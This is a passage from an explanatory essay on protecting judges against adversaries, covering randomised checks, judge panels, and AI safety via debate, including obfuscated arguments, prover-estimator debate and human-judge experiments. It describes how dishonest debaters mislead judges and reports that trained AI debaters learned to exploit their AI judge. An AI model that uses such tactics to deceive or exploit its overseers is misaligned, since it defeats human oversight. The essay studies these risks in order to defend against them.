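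This works only if the customer can see the rule. If he can't, the supplier will look at the orders in secret, the customer will expect that, and they will be back to 1 each. Heller and Winter suggest that people often learn each other's rules from past behaviour or from what is said beforehand, as when a used-car seller insists that he never bargains.

The other side must also stand to gain from the rule. Heller and Winter prove that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, following a rule of this kind never raises a player's average payoff. The poacher who always goes to site A and the wholesaler who trusts anyone with ten paid invoices both follow rules that an opponent can exploit.

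Against an opponent, a visible rule has to be acceptable in its worst case as well as on average. The wholesaler could refuse to give a customer more credit than the profit she has already made from him. A man who had paid ten invoices, at £100 profit each, could then disappear with at most £1,000 worth of goods, so at worst she would break even on him. The rule would work just as well if customers knew about it. But honest new customers with large orders would have to pay in advance, and some would go elsewhere.

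### Checks that nobody can predict

If the wholesaler has time to investigate only a fifth of her orders, she should choose which ones at random. If she investigates every fifth order, a swindler who knows the pattern can place his just after a check. With random checks, he can't predict whether she will investigate his order, even if he knows the odds.

Whether this deters him depends on what he loses if she catches him. Suppose he gains £2,000 from an order that she doesn't check:

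| His loss if caught | His average result when she checks a fifth at random | Share she must check to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | +£1,500 | More than 80% |
| £10,000 | −£400 | More than 17% |

Once swindlers stay away, a judge's random checks will find nothing, and she may be tempted to stop. It therefore helps if she commits publicly to the odds of a check without making it predictable which cases she will check.

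Random checks stop opponents from choosing a moment when nobody is looking, but they don't help if the person checking can't recognise the fraud. The theory behind them is solid in zero-sum games like the poacher's. People should use dice or a computer to randomise, because their own choices are as predictable as those of the rock-paper-scissors players. Courts that assign cases at random use the same idea to stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge.

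### Adding more judges

Take again the judge who is wrong on 1% of questions and the opponent who can recognise his errors. Suppose three such judges decide by majority and err independently. By the voting formula, they give a wrong answer to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ of all questions, or about 0.03%. The opponent now has to find a question that at least two of them get wrong:

| | Wrong on ordinary questions | Opponent succeeds with 100 candidates | Opponent succeeds with 10,000 candidates |
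|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Three judges | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |
| Five judges | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |

Using three judges instead of one triples the work of reaching a verdict, but it forces the opponent to search about 34 times as long for the same chance of success. The extra work is worthwhile against a person who has to think up each question, but less so against a program that can generate 10,000 overnight.

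Adding judges helps this much only if their errors are independent. If all three judges make exactly the same errors, the panel is wrong on 1% of questions, and the opponent's chance of success with 100 candidates returns to 63%. Suppose instead that a tenth of each judge's errors are on questions that every judge gets wrong, and the rest are independent. The opponent's chance is then 12%, compared with 3% if all the errors were independent, and adding judges cannot bring it below 9.5%. Real judges probably share more of their errors than that, as the members of Blinder and Morgan's groups seem to have done.

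Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of judges as part of five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Single judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of the best panel method, a vote that gave some judges more weight, rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Since it was the best of several methods, part of its lead may be luck. When AI models weaker than the debaters acted as judges, no panel method improved accuracy significantly, even with more judges.

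The makeup of a panel seems to matter when judges discuss a debate. When the judges were similar, a minority that started with the right view gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong view adopted the right one. This happened even when the minority with the right view was more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed. These results are encouraging about panels in ordinary use, but nobody in the experiments was searching for questions that a whole panel would get wrong.

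### Narrowing the disagreement

A panel answers the same question several times, whereas debate aims to replace a hard question with an easy one. Suppose a dishonest debater overstates the sum of a million numbers. Her opponent asks for the sum of each half. If her two answers add up to her total, at least one must be too high. He picks a half she overstated and asks for the sum of each half of that. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

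*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) draws an analogy with results from the theory of computation. In an idealised debate between perfect players, a judge who can carry out only short checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems whose solutions may take far too long for anyone to write out in full.

People don't play perfectly, and the first serious tests of debate with people went badly. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes work from 2020 in which people served as the debaters and the judges. The debates were about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In earlier free-form debates, capable and motivated judges were still unreliable after about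 an hour. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from their weak points.

The researchers therefore made the debaters split their arguments into separate claims and pursue one at a time. Dishonest debaters then took advantage of ambiguous words. For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If her opponent challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count looks fine to a judge who sees only that one.

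The remedy was *cross-examination*. With AI debaters, the system saves a copy of the debater when she makes her claims. Her opponent can later ask the copy what "between" meant, without the copy knowing which claim he plans to attack. If 5 belongs to only one of the two ranges, the other claim is false. If it belongs to both, she has counted it twice. If copies give contradictory answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

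The researchers couldn't save a copy of a human debater, so they suggested substitutes, such as teams of two in which the partner waits outside the room and then has to explain what the debater meant. They hadn't yet tried that version. They found cross-examination promising in several worked examples, but a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it would be much stronger evidence.

### When neither side can find the flaw

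Barnes and Christiano then found a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither knows where the mistake is. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody is known to have found. An honest debater can prove that it isn't prime with quick tests that don't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors. If the honest debater has to guess each time the dishonest one divides the range, he is very unlikely to reach the mistake. With ten divisions and one mistake, his chance is about 1 in 1,000.

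This particular argument looks so different from an honest proof that a judge might learn to distrust it. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these were much harder to tell apart from honest ones. The debater supports the wrong answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. She then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. She soon has either a true claim to defend or many plausible false ones to rely on.

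The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. In some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. They had no solution, and concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short or robust enough for a random search to expose any fatal weakness.

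*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One debater, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. If she can't find a probability that is wrong, the estimator wins.

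In the RSA example, the estimator can give each of the two claims a 50% chance. To beat him, the prover would have to know which estimate is too low, and that requires knowing something about where the factors are. Both sides are equally ignorant of this, but the ignorance now puts the prover at a disadvantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than she does.

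The drawback is that an honest prover can lose when defending a true claim. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance, the conclusion gets only a 37% chance. The prover may be unable to show that 99% was too low for any particular claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. Many overlapping tests of a program might provide such an argument, but a proof might not if an error in any one line would invalidate it.

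Stability was difficult to define correctly, and an early version of the main theorem contained an error that three of the researchers later found and corrected. The case for the protocol also rests on proofs about algorithms rather than trials with people. It is not yet known whether a person can follow such a debate, or whether debaters can state useful probabilities about the kinds of claims people argue over.

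### Letting the sceptic overrule the judge

All these forms of debate end with a person answering a small question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing methods assume one person can answer each of these questions clearly and correctly. In difficult research, experts may disagree even about the small questions. If the judge has a systematic weakness, dishonest debaters can steer the argument towards it.

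The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has proposed a debate that allows for such mistakes. Alice tries to convince the judge of a claim and Bob tries to refute it. The judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore choose a set of questions on which to overrule the judge and supply his own answers. If *R*(*x*) = 1 means that Bob overrules the judge on question *x*, and *μ* is the mix of questions, his choice must satisfy

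Pr[*R*(*x*) = 1] ≤ *ε*, for *x* drawn from *μ*.

Suppose *μ* consists of 1,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. If Alice's argument needs the judge to agree with her on five questions, Bob overrules one and she loses. If she has 25 separate pieces of evidence, any 13 of which would be enough, she still has 15 after Bob overrules ten, so she wins. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size.

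This protects the judge because one of Bob's options is to pick the questions that the judge gets wrong and correct them. A false claim then has to get past a judge who in effect makes no mistakes. As with prover-estimator debate, true claims that depend on a few crucial answers are at a disadvantage. It's less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob may not be able to find the judge's errors.

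The main difficulty is choosing *μ*. One candidate is the natural distribution, where the judge's track record may support a low *ε*. But suppose people normally face a million equally common questions, and only 50 of them bear on whether a certain bridge is safe. Those 50 make up 0.005% of the total, so with an *ε* of 1%, Bob can overrule them all, and no argument about the bridge could win. A critic of the proposal raised a similar objection, assuming that Bob chooses his set after he hears what the debate is about.

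The other candidate is the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Researchers can observe it directly, and Bob can't use up his allowance on it as easily. But the track record no longer supports the assumption about *ε*, because trained debaters may lead the judge to strange questions that he rarely meets elsewhere, and he may get most of them wrong.

The critic also asked how anyone could measure *ε* when the method is meant for questions without known answers. The reply gave two approaches. When a team of experts with plenty of time can produce better answers than the judge, developers can estimate *ε* by comparing the two sets of answers, as long as the questions come from the right mix. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little. This would protect the judge as much as the task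 allows, but nobody would know whether that was enough, and the reply described this option as less than ideal.

### Testing the judges

Researchers need experiments to find out how often people misjudge debates, and on which questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers could run these experiments without waiting for better AI. People could play the AI debaters, and psychologists could study whether human judges reward honesty.

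One hypothesis is that debate has a threshold for how good the judge must be. If a judge is good enough, honest debaters can point out his biases and he will correct them; otherwise, debaters will learn to win by exploiting those biases. When this hypothesis was proposed, nobody knew which side of the threshold most people fall on, or whether a single threshold exists for all questions.

Irving and Askell also hoped that some people would turn out to be "superjudges". In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, some amateurs consistently predicted world events better than many professionals, and a short training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether judging can also be taught, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether teams judge better than individuals. If people turn out to be very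 bad at judging some kinds of question, developers could stop AI systems from trying to answer them. This may be the most reliable protection, but it gives up any value the answers would have had.

Such experiments can easily make judges look better than they are. Honest debaters may win only because the liars are inexperienced, so the liars need practice before anyone measures the judges. People also give themselves away in ways that an AI system might not. In one game, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only the rectangles they draw and one pixel that each of them chooses. The honest debater usually won in informal play. But a judge could also catch a human liar by asking both players to list as many details as they can in 15 seconds, whereas an AI system might lie as fluently as it tells the truth.

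Small changes in procedure can also matter. In an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science, even the layperson in the room believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question and the honest expert didn't notice. In a second debate on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert.

Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research. Within about a year, the physics debates showed how well a practised liar could mislead judges. Later researchers looked for stronger debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment that hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judges hadn't read. The debaters could show verified quotations, which the judges could check their arguments against. In the similar trial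 by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

Carro and colleagues' experiments bear on two of Irving and Askell's questions. Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often, so confidence could help identify good verdicts when nobody knows the answer. When judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

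Their debaters followed instructions to argue for one side and had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. Researchers who do train debaters have mostly used AI judges. In one study from 2026, which Carro and colleagues review, training made verdicts on mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another found that training with debate led to less of this exploitation than a standard method that uses AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison across four games in which debate was the most successful way for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one, although every method worked less well as the stronger system improved.

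Repeating these training studies with people would be expensive. Irving and Askell thought that training an advanced AI system on human judgement might take millions of short interactions with thousands or tens of thousands of people, some of whom would also need training.
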